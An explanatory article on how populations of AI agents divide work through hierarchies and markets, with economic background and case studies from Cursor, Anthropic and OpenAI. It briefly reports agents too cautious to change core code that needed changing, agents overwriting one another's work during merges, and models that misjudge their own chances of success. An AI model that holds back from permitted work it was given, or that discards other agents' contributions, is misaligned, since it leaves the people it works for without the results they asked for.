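# Hierarchies and markets among populations of AI agents: how specialists emerge and what the risks are

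## Populations of AI agents and the problem of dividing their work

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions toward a goal. In 2026 most agents are built around a language model, and people often run them in groups, from a handful that share a programming job to thousands that work on one mathematical proof. A population is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another's work. Every population needs some way to decide which agent does what. In a hierarchy, some agents assign work to others and check it. In a market, agents bid for work, and prices determine who does it. Both arrangements are much older than computers, and economists were comparing them in the 1930s. In either, some agents may become specialists, doing a narrow range of tasks better or more cheaply than the rest, even though no designer gave them that role. Populations also bring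 risks that a lone agent does not, such as collusion and failures that no single agent intends.

### What an agent is, and why people run many of them

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It processes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is often a single token, and a rare word is often split into several. The prompt is the text given to the model, and it contains the instructions and any material the task requires. The model produces its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text it uses to predict the next.

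On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out some of that text as actions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, and the software executes it and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes its next command, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the software ends the loop. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

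Every turn of the loop adds text, which can accumulate only up to the limit of the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A tutorial on noqta.tn lists a window of 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 200,000 for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. Usage is also priced by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the newer Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a run that takes in 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $2.40.

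The most obvious reason to use several agents is speed, since ten agents can read ten files at the same time. Another is that each agent's context window is limited. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes on an event for software developers, records the advice of Clement Pang, who had spent six months building a system for running many agents. Pang keeps a job's specification outside any one agent's window, where all the agents can read and edit it, and lets a long-running agent brief a fresh one and then stop. Starting with an empty window can also help. Agents that reviewed code without having seen the discussion behind it regularly spotted options that the original agent had missed. Dividing a job can also save money, because an operator can send the easy parts to a less expensive model. By the tutorial's figures, Sonnet 5's price for input text is less than a third of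 Fable 5's.

By late 2026, some populations had thousands of agents. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and solved it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

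Adding more AI agents may not make a population much more capable. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mainly make work faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. Naam concedes that the experimental data are thin. On this view, the benefit of more agents depends heavily on whether a problem can be split into parts, and no method of assigning the work can help if it can't.

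### Three tasks and three agents

Suppose three employees of one company each have a task for an agent. One needs a bug in a program fixed, another needs a contract translated, and the third needs a set of figures checked. Each task is worth $10 if the agent gets it right and nothing otherwise. Three agents are available, and each has time for one task. Agent A runs on a large model, agent B on a medium one and agent C on a small one. The table gives each agent's chance of success on each task, followed by the expected gain in dollars, which is 10 times the chance of success, minus the cost of the run.

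| Agent and cost of a run | Repair the program | Translate the contract | Check the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3.00 | 95%, gain 6.50 | 90%, gain 6.00 | 90%, gain 6.00 |
| B, 1.00 | 60%, gain 5.00 | 85%, gain 7.50 | 80%, gain 7.00 |
| C, 0.20 | 20%, gain 1.80 | 50%, gain 4.80 | 70%, gain 6.80 |

There are six ways to pair the agents with the tasks. The best has A repair the program and gives B the contract and C the figures, for a total gain of $20.80. The worst yields $14.80. Whether an agent suits a task depends on what else it could be doing. Agent A is the most skilled at all three tasks, yet the company should use it only for the repair. Agent B beats C on the figures by 20 cents, so the employee with the figures would rather have B. But with B on the figures, the best remaining option is to give C the contract, which lowers the total to $18.30.

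Anyone with the whole table could calculate the best pairing, and fast methods exist for much larger tables. In practice, nobody has the whole table. Each employee knows what their own task involves and what it is worth. The evidence of an agent's skill is in the records of its earlier runs, which may cover quite different work. The cost of a run depends on how many tokens the task needs, which nobody knows beforehand. The allocation problem is to match tasks with agents when this information is scattered and some of it does not exist yet.

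### Prices and orders

Economists met the same difficulty in whole societies. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant facts, but no mind ever does. Much of what matters is what Hayek called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which ship will sail half empty. A central planner works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, even though a decision may depend on those differences.

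Hayek's answer was the price system, in which a single number, the price, gives people the information they need to act on. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and its users use less of it. Most of them never learn what happened to the supply, and they don't need to. Makers of substitutes for tin, and of substitutes for those substitutes, adjust in turn.

Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI agents. Copies of one model share everything they learned in training, so their knowledge is less scattered than people's. A lead agent, the one at the top of a hierarchy, can also open its workers' files, whereas a planner had no such access to what a ship-owner knew. But the lead agent can read only as much at once as its context window holds. If 999 workers each hold 200,000 tokens of working material, the total is about 200 million tokens, or 200 times what fits in a window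 of 1 million. The lead agent therefore has to rely on summaries, which lose details just as Hayek's statistics did.

Using a market also has costs, which Coase had earlier used in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why firms exist at all if prices coordinate production so well. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because of an order, not because a price has changed. Coase borrowed the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of exchange. In a market, buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This is most useful when the buyer cannot specify the work in advance, as with a long programming job whose later steps depend on the earlier ones.

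Coase then had to explain why a single giant firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, each additional transaction tends to cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where resources would do most good. The firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making the same exchange on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

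Some of Coase's contemporaries held that firms exist because specialised work would fall into chaos without someone to integrate it. Coase replied that prices already integrate it, so specialisation alone does not justify a boss. The case for a boss depends on whether managing the work costs less than arranging it through a market. Cheap computing lowers both costs, since software can produce a bid or an instruction in seconds, so it does not settle the question. Coase noted the same ambiguity about the telephone, which would make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more.

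### How computer science took up the two ideas

Bidding among machines is several decades older than language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules for computers in a network to distribute tasks without a central controller. A computer with a task acts as its manager and announces it to the others, giving a short description, the conditions bidders must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline for bids. Each idle computer ranks the announcements whose conditions it meets and may bid on one of them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, which it can do before the deadline if it receives a satisfactory bid. The winning bidder does the work and reports the result.

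Smith's main example was a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. The managers had processing power but no sensors, so they announced a task for which only computers with sensors in the right area could bid. These computers chose the nearest manager to keep communication easy. The managers chose among the bidders to get a good spread of positions and sensor types. A contract formed only when a manager and a bidder chose each other.

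These bids described abilities but included no prices. In the example of the three tasks, that can pair agents with the wrong tasks. If the employee with the figures announces first, agents B and C both bid, and B wins because it is slightly better. B is then busy when the contract needs translating. If both announcements had been open at the same time, B could have ranked the translation higher and bid on that instead. The result depends on timing because the employee with the figures cannot tell from the bids how much a colleague is about to need B.

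A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of those smaller contracts. Bidding thus produces a hierarchy, and a computer can be manager in one contract and contractor in another. Smith also let a manager that already knew the right contractor award the work without an announcement, which saves the kind of cost Coase described. The protocol suits problems that break into fairly independent parts. It relies on the computers cooperating and has no step for checking whether bidders describe themselves truthfully.

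Prices came in with market-oriented programming, a method that Wellman, in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, put forward in 1993. The designer invents a small economy by naming the goods and creating agents that consume or produce them. A program then looks for a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices at which two conditions hold: every agent is making its best choice given the prices, and for every good the amount in demand equals the amount in supply. What the agents buy and sell at those prices is the plan. The textbook procedure for finding them adjusts each price in steps:

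new price = old price + α × (quantity in demand − quantity in supply)

Here α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Wellman's own system, WALRAS, had a separate auction for each good. An agent sent each auction a schedule of how much it would buy or sell at every price. The auction then found the price at which supply equaled demand, and the agents revised their other bids in response. This continued until no bid needed changing. The agents did not have to negotiate with one another or know that the others existed.

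Charging for agent B's time corrects the pairing of the three tasks. When employees pay only B's running cost, two of them want it. An added charge of 50 cents lowers B's gain on the figures to $6.50, below the $6.80 that C offers, so that employee switches to C. The translation still gains $7.00 with B, against $6.00 with A. Each employee now wants a different agent, and the pairing is the best one. Any charge between 20 cents and $1.50 produces this pairing without anyone having to see the whole table.

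In theory, no agent can do better at such an equilibrium without another doing worse. This result assumes that goods divide smoothly, which whole runs of an agent do not, and that agents take prices as given rather than trying to influence them. The search for prices may also fail to settle. Wellman cites a condition under which it does settle: when the price of one good rises, demand for the others must not fall. Goods that people use together violate this condition. If a job needs both a programming agent and a testing agent, a higher price for the programmer reduces demand for the tester too.

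Hierarchies and markets both reduce the number of communication links a population needs. If every agent in a population of n can message every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents. A tree, in which each agent except the top one reports to exactly one other, needs only n − 1 links. Martin's team of one lead and 999 helpers is a tree with 999 links. With 1,000 agents, a market for a single good needs 1,000 links, one from each agent to the auction, and more when agents trade in several goods.

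Connecting every agent only to a lead reduces the number of links but can increase the traffic the lead must handle. If 999 helpers each send the lead a 1,000-token report, one round totals 999,000 tokens, nearly filling a context window of 1 million tokens. If about 31 of those helpers serve as deputies, each with about 31 workers, there are still 999 links, but the lead reads only about 31 reports.

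Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that language-model agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a result. They struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

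## Hierarchies: how a lead agent splits work and checks it

A hierarchy extends this tool-like arrangement to a whole population. The lead agent splits the job into parts and assigns them to workers. The workers carry out their parts, and the lead or another agent checks the results. Parts that pass go into the shared product, and the lead reassigns the rest. This cycle repeats until the job is done.

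### One cycle of the work

Suppose an online shop that sells only in dollars wants to accept euros as well. The lead agent reads the shop's program and finds three parts to change: the database of prices, the pages that show them and the code that charges the customer. The pages and the charging code depend on how the database stores a currency. If the lead leaves that choice to the worker agent changing the database, the other two workers have to wait. If the lead first decides that every price will be a whole number of cents plus a three-letter currency code, all three can start immediately.

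A worker starts with an empty context window, so its instructions must contain whatever it cannot find out for itself. An engineer at Anthropic had agents write a compiler in parallel and found that each new agent spent a lot of time orienting itself. The lead can shorten this time by telling the worker which files matter, what format the other workers are using and which tests the result has to pass.

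The lead can let other agents claim tasks instead of assigning every task itself. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani describes how teams of agents do this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They share a list of tasks that records which ones depend on others. When an agent finishes a task, the software unblocks the tasks that depended on it, and any idle agent can claim one. Team members can also message one another, whereas Claude Code's simpler "subagents" can report only to the agent that started them.

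Checking matters more as the number of parts grows. Suppose a job has 60 parts, all of which must be right, and each worker succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If the lead catches every failure and has another worker retry that part once, the chance that a given part is still wrong falls to 0.01 × 0.01, and the whole job succeeds 99.4% of the time.

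Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes the kinds of reviewer that Cursor, which makes programming tools, tried in its large groups of agents. Some reviewers saw the full record of a worker's run, some saw only the result, and some saw only the current program. Others ran on a different model from the worker. No kind caught everything, but reviewers that miss different errors work well together. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three, compared with 20% if they all miss the same errors. Lin suspects that combining reviewers did much to keep the quality up, and notes that reviewing work costs far less than doing it.

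Merging combines the accepted parts. A merge conflict occurs when two agents have changed the same code in incompatible ways. Parts that pass their own tests may also fail together, so the merged program needs testing again. Near the end of the compiler project, agents often broke existing features while adding new ones, until the engineer set up automatic tests that blocked such changes.

When a part fails, the lead sends it back to a worker and explains why. The lead can use the same worker, start a new one or split the part further. If several parts fail for the same reason, the plan is probably wrong. In the shop, for example, a format that records amounts in whole cents would not work for a currency that divides into thousandths, and the lead would have to change the format for every worker.

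### Why planning and execution go to different agents

An agent doing a large job alone has to keep track of the overall goal, its place in the plan, and the details of the current part. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long jobs, either losing sight of the goal or doing the current part badly. In Cursor's design, planners never write code, so details don't fill their context windows, and workers never plan, so each can use its whole window for one narrow part.

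Delegation can greatly reduce the amount of text each agent has to hold. Suppose a job has 100 parts, and each requires an agent to read 30,000 tokens of code and test results. A single agent would accumulate 3 million tokens, three times the capacity of a 1-million-token context window, and would have to discard or summarise most of them. If each part goes to a separate worker, no worker holds much more than 30,000 tokens. With 500 tokens of instructions for each part and a 500-token report on each result, the planner accumulates 100,000 tokens.

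Dividing the work also reduces rereading. At each turn of its loop, an agent processes all the text so far. If every turn adds t tokens, the total after n turns is

t × n(n + 1)/2

A single agent that rereads its whole history at every turn processes about 500 million tokens over 1,000 turns of 1,000 tokens each. Ten agents that take 100 turns each process about 50 million between them. The saving in money is smaller, because companies that sell access to models usually charge less for text the model has already processed, and because each worker needs its own instructions.

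Lin suspects that Cursor's system can grow more because of this saving than because many agents work at once. If so, a hierarchy should help even when its workers run one after another. Cursor did not test the two effects separately.

### Cursor's reconstruction of SQLite

Early in 2026, Cursor had a group of agents build a web browser from scratch. The browser showed that the approach could work but was far from polished. Cursor then redesigned the system and tested the old and new versions by having each write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no access to its source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet.

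Planner agents split the job and could pass large pieces to other planners, while worker agents wrote the code. Cursor graded the result on a test suite of millions of database queries with known answers. Nobody told the agents about the suite, and Cursor's staff afterwards checked the code for cheating and shortcuts.

Cursor tried four combinations of models. Two used a single model for both roles, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5. In the other two, a strong model (Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5) planned, and the fast, inexpensive Composer 2.5 did the rest. After four hours, the new design scored 73% to 85%, depending on the models, and the old design scored 11% to 77%. Every combination later reached 100% under the new design.

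The gap was widest with Grok 4.5, where Cursor had to pause the old design before the two-hour mark.

| Grok 4.5 in both roles | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Score at four hours | none, paused early | 80% |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54 | 9 |

The old design made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new design's pace, but it had more than one conflict per commit. Much of this activity was agents undoing one another's work or colliding with it. Lin attributes this to several coordination failures, each of which the new design tries to fix.

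One failure was duplicate design. Planners that had no information about each other built the same thing in different ways, and the old run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Cursor fixed this by changing the planners' prompts. Planners must now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and make sure that the same question isn't decided in two branches of the tree.

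Planners that did know about each other sometimes reversed each other's changes to the same files. Merging software cannot settle disagreements about design, so in the new system agents record each decision in a shared document. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two planners have contradicted each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

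Workers were also bad at resolving merge conflicts. To do it well, a worker would have to stop and learn what the other agent was trying to achieve. Instead, it usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up its own. A neutral agent now resolves each conflict.

Some files grew far too large because many agents each added a little and no agent was responsible for the overall size. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents edited the file with the most conflicts. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller files.

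In the last failure, agents were too cautious to change core code even when it needed changing, a habit that Lin says they learned from working on existing programs alongside people. An agent may now make a focused change outside its own part if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then stops compiling, and the agents working on that code find the comment and adapt.

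The new design also produced much smaller programs. With Fable 5 as planner, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old design's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new design's had 9,908. A smaller program is easier for people and agents to read, although a low line count alone doesn't mean the code is good.

Costs under the new design ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 working, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Almost all of the difference came from the workers. In the GPT-5.5 run, workers cost $9,373 and planning about $1,200. In the run with Opus and Composer, workers cost $411 and planning about $900. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so using a cheaper model for them saves a lot. According to Lin, quality held up because only a few moments in a large job need the strongest model, such as the original division of the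 work. After that, a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions.

The planner's price per token was a poor guide to the total cost of the run. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so many fewer tokens that planning with it cost slightly less. The workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, so the whole run cost substantially more. Shorter plans may have left the workers with more to figure out, though Cursor did not establish the cause.

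The experiment is good evidence that coordination rules matter, because the models and the time limit stayed the same while the rules changed. It doesn't show which fix mattered most, since Cursor introduced them together. Both designs were hierarchies, so it doesn't show that a hierarchy beats other arrangements. Cursor did run Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally. SQLite's source code is public, so the models had probably seen it in training. A program with no published example to imitate might be harder to plan.

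### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics suits a hierarchy better than most software does, because a computer can check every part of a proof completely. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising it means rewriting every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify the logic. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of the theorem, which dozens of its agents had written over 11 days in August.

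Their early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose researchers helped build Prove2Me, the platform that solved the problem. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements from which it follows. An agent could look up in the graph which unproved statements were ready to work on, so it did not have to remember the whole project.

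The obvious alternative, having all the agents fill gaps in one set of files, works badly for large proofs, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). A change in one file forces the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with one another. Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can alter a statement after publication, so other agents can build on it before anyone has proved it.

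To split a hard theorem, an agent writes a proof that assumes several smaller statements. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, so if each smaller statement is then proved, the theorem is proved too. This removes a risk that remains in the online shop, where the lead learns only at the merge whether the parts fit together.

A division can still go wrong if one of the smaller statements is false, since agents could spend days trying to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. They also checked estimates of difficulty. One agent had estimated that a statement would take a few days, but another noticed that its proof needed a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

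Such estimates were unreliable even in the agents' shared plan. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but the agents finished it that evening. People occasionally gave instructions about priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

In November, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a strict hierarchy and more ordinary tools. According to Martin, one lead agent and 999 helpers had to prove 60 statements, the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. They received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas, or smaller theorems, from the earlier run. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear, but gave no other advice on organising the team.

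Each agent worked in an isolated virtual machine with several layers of safety controls. Earlier runs on a single shared machine had reached a limit of about 100 agents, and more than half of those runs stopped or had to restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The agents submitted proofs to a shared repository, where a program graded them. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

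| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Coordination | shared graph, some human direction | one lead, shared database |

The November team was about nine times faster and wrote a much shorter proof, but hierarchy is only one possible reason. The team ran on an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, while the September run used a model roughly comparable to Fable 5.1. The November team also started with milestones and lemmas that the earlier team lacked, so someone had already done part of the hardest planning, which is finding a good initial way to divide the problem.

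Many of the 1,000 agents also seem to have spent most of the time not writing. On average, each produced about 70,000 output tokens an hour, compared with about 450,000 an hour for each agent on the September team, if that team had 50 agents. Helpers may have spent long periods waiting for Lean to check a proof, or too few statements may have been ready to work on. In either case, the extra agents shortened the run by much less than they would have if speed had risen in proportion to the number of agents.

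### Coordination through a shared environment

In both Fermat runs, agents coordinated partly by reading what others had left behind. This is called stigmergy, in which individuals change a shared environment and the changes guide whoever comes next. For example, an ant that finds food lays a scent trail on its way home, and other ants follow the trail without having met the first one. A new statement in Prove2Me's graph guides later agents in the same way, as does the comment that an agent in Cursor's system leaves beside a change to core code.

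Stigmergy greatly reduces the number of messages the lead has to send. Telling 999 helpers separately that a lemma now has a proof would take 999 messages. A single database entry replaces them, and only the agents that need the lemma have to look it up. The entry also remains after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

Cursor took the idea further with the Field Guide, a folder of notes that the agents write and edit for themselves. The software puts the guide's index page into the prompt of every new agent. A model does not learn permanently from a run, so an agent has to write down any surprising discovery for later agents to benefit from it. The only rule is a limit on the number of lines, which forces agents to choose what is worth keeping. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurements. A wrong entry would reach every new agent, so shared notes need checking as code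 does.

### How OpenAI organised the Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's agents worked on a problem that nobody knew how to divide, which was whether the equations that describe a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes separate groups of agents that could communicate only within their own group. The groups received different versions of the problem. Some had to prove that the motion stays smooth, and others had to prove that it can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it showed that a breakdown is possible.

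OpenAI needed only one group to succeed, whereas a job split into parts, like the shop, needs every part to work. If 60 independent approaches each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Approaches that fail for the same reason add much less to that chance, so OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different ones.

OpenAI's staff did much of what a lead agent would do. They began with several famous problems at once. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The successful group had received such a prompt. Keeping groups apart at first preserves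 a variety of approaches, because a popular but mistaken idea can't spread to everyone. Sharing results later lets groups use each other's findings.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so most of the writing was probably each agent's own work and not conversation. OpenAI did not say whether the agents within a group had a leader, so the run is evidence for directing groups centrally but provides little evidence about how to organise the agents within a group.

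### Where a lead agent becomes the weak point

A lead agent can keep only a limited number of workers busy. If a task takes a worker T minutes, and the lead needs s minutes to read the result and write the next assignment, the lead can serve at most T/s workers. If each task takes an hour and the lead spends half a minute on it, that limit is 120 workers. Keeping 999 workers busy at the same speed would require tasks longer than eight hours. Larger teams therefore need intermediate leads, or a list from which workers can take tasks themselves.

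Checking and merging can hold up a team in the same way. Chen and colleagues point out that in earlier projects where many agents wrote Lean proofs, every change went through a single queue, which became the bottleneck and only grew longer as workers were added.

The lead is also a single point of failure. If it misunderstands the job, the product will be wrong even if every worker follows its instructions perfectly, whereas a worker's misunderstanding makes only one part wrong, and a check may catch it. The lead may also stop too soon. During the November Fermat run, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

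A model's quirks can have similar effects when the whole hierarchy runs on it. Cursor had planned to use GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite experiment but found that it reacted more strongly than other models to literal and emphatic wording in prompts. Its runs went out of control in ways Cursor had not seen with other models, so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

Removing the lead agent may not help. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) found that naming a team leader and stating clear priorities improved results when agents working for different users shared a budget.

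Every handoff can also lose detail. A planner turns the principal's request into instructions, another planner may divide those instructions further, and the workers' reports get shorter at each level on the way back. If each of four handoffs preserved 90% of the relevant detail, about 66% would remain. Lin compares Cursor's system to a compiler, which also translates a description into something more concrete in several steps. Unlike a compiler, a planner is likely but not certain to preserve the meaning at each step.

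The loss can be hard to notice even in formal mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that judged only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original. Prove2Me has people check a small core of each project, made up of the goal, its definitions and the main milestones. An agent that has not seen the original translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original. A lead agent could similarly have a worker restate its task before starting.

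Assigning work is also easier when the workers are interchangeable. In the November Fermat run, all 999 helpers ran on the same model, so the lead did not have to work out which was best at algebra. Cursor used different models for planning and coding, but its staff assigned them before the run began. A lead with a mixed set of workers, like agents A, B and C in the earlier example, would need to know each one's cost and chance of success on each task.

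## Auctions for single tasks and what agents must know about themselves

An auction lets a lead agent, or a person, assign a task without first working out every worker's cost and chance of success. Each agent states a price, and the auction assigns the task based on those prices. Good rules can make honest bidding the best strategy. But an honest bid can still be wrong if the agent misjudges its own abilities, and in most tests so far language models have predicted their own success badly.

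### First-price and second-price auctions

When agents compete to do a task, the lowest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner receives the amount it bid. Suppose three agents can do a task at costs of $2, $3 and $5. The $2 agent gains nothing by bidding $2, so it has to ask for more, ideally just under the next-lowest bid. If it expects that bid to be $4 and asks for $3.90, the $3 agent can win by asking for $3.50. The task is then done at a cost of $3 when it could have been done for $2.

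The best first-price bid therefore depends on the competition. In a simple case, n bidders want to buy an item, the highest bid wins, and each bidder knows only that the others' values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. According to auction theory, each bidder should then offer (n − 1)/n of what the item is worth to it, which is two-thirds with three bidders and 90% with ten. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as its benchmark.

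A second-price auction removes the need to guess. The lowest bidder still wins the task but receives the amount of the next-lowest bid. If the three agents bid their costs, the $2 agent wins, receives $3 and makes $1 profit.

The proof that honest bidding is best goes back to the economist William Vickrey in 1961. Let c be an agent's cost and m the lowest bid among its rivals. If the agent wins, its profit is m − c, so its own bid affects only whether it wins. If m is greater than c, a bid of c wins the task at a profit, and a higher bid risks losing it. If m is less than c, winning would lose money. A bid of c avoids that, but a lower bid might win. If m equals c, the agent makes nothing either way. So no other bid ever does better than c, and some do worse.

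The proof covers a single auction in which bidders have not agreed on their prices beforehand. It also assumes that the agent knows c and can work out the right bid.

Older language models often failed to work out the right bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four of them bid on items worth between $0 and $49 in second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. On average, all four bid too little, from $0.50 below the item's value for Claude 3.5 Haiku to $5.30 below for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-4o bid 82% to 88% of the value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, although each rule calls for a different strategy. It seems to have used a strategy suited to first-price auctions in all three.

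Gemma's average shortfall dropped to $0.30 when the same auction was presented with a price that rose in steps and the agent only had to decide whether to stay in. Explaining the possible outcomes in the prompt reduced the four models' average error from $3.20 to $1.29.

More capable models need less help. In Shah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends. But models can differ greatly under the same rule. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 1 of 30. The outcome was still efficient every time.

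In all these experiments, the prompt told the agent what the item was worth to it, but nobody can tell an agent what a programming task will cost it or whether it will succeed.

### What a market gains when agents know their limits

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) use a small mathematical model to show why self-knowledge is valuable. A principal gains v if a task gets done. A cheap agent L succeeds with probability p_L and costs c_L. A better but more expensive agent H succeeds with probability p_H and costs c_H. The principal pays for each attempt, even if it fails. Without a market, the principal could always use H, always use L, or run both at once and keep any successful result.

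In the market, each agent knows before bidding whether it can do this particular task. An agent that can't do it stays out, and one that can bids its cost. L therefore wins every task it can do, and H wins those that only H can do. The expected gain is

p_L(v − c_L) + (1 − p_L)p_H(v − c_H)

Suppose the task is worth $10, L succeeds half the time at a cost of $1, and H succeeds 80% of the time at a cost of $3. If their successes are independent, the four arrangements compare as follows.

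| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always use H | 0.8 × 10 − 3 | $5.00 |
| Always use L | 0.5 × 10 − 1 | $4.00 |
| Run both at once | 0.9 × 10 − 4 | $5.00 |
| Market | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 7 | $7.30 |

The market completes 90% of tasks, the same share as running both agents, but spends an average of $1.70 per task instead of $4. It never pays two agents for the same task, and it pays nobody for the one task in ten that neither can do. As long as v exceeds both costs, none of the three fixed arrangements can beat the market, because it always picks the cheapest agent that will succeed.

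The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of trying L first and running H only if L fails. That yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 × 3 = $6.50, about two-thirds of the way from $5.00 to the market's $7.30, and the agents don't need to know anything about themselves. But it takes longer and requires a cheap, reliable way to check results, such as a set of tests for a bug fix.

The $7.30 depends on agents knowing whether they can do the task. Suppose instead that each agent knows only its average success rate and is paid only when it succeeds. To break even, it has to bid its cost divided by its chance of success, which is $2 for L and $3.75 for H. If the lowest bid wins, L gets every task, and the expected gain drops to $4, less than the principal would get by ignoring the bids and always using H.

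Overconfidence has the same effect if L bids on every task as though it were sure to succeed. If only H bids this way, the gain is still $7.00, because L still takes the tasks it can do. Overconfidence is therefore most harmful in cheap agents, which win whenever they claim they can do a task.

Fradkin and Krishnan point out that agents in a real market don't need perfect knowledge. Bidding can help if agents have even a little information that the principal lacks about their chances of success.

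### How well models predict their own success

Fradkin and Krishnan checked whether models have such information using 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each problem and estimated their chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens the attempt would use. The table compares the average estimates with the actual results.

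| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
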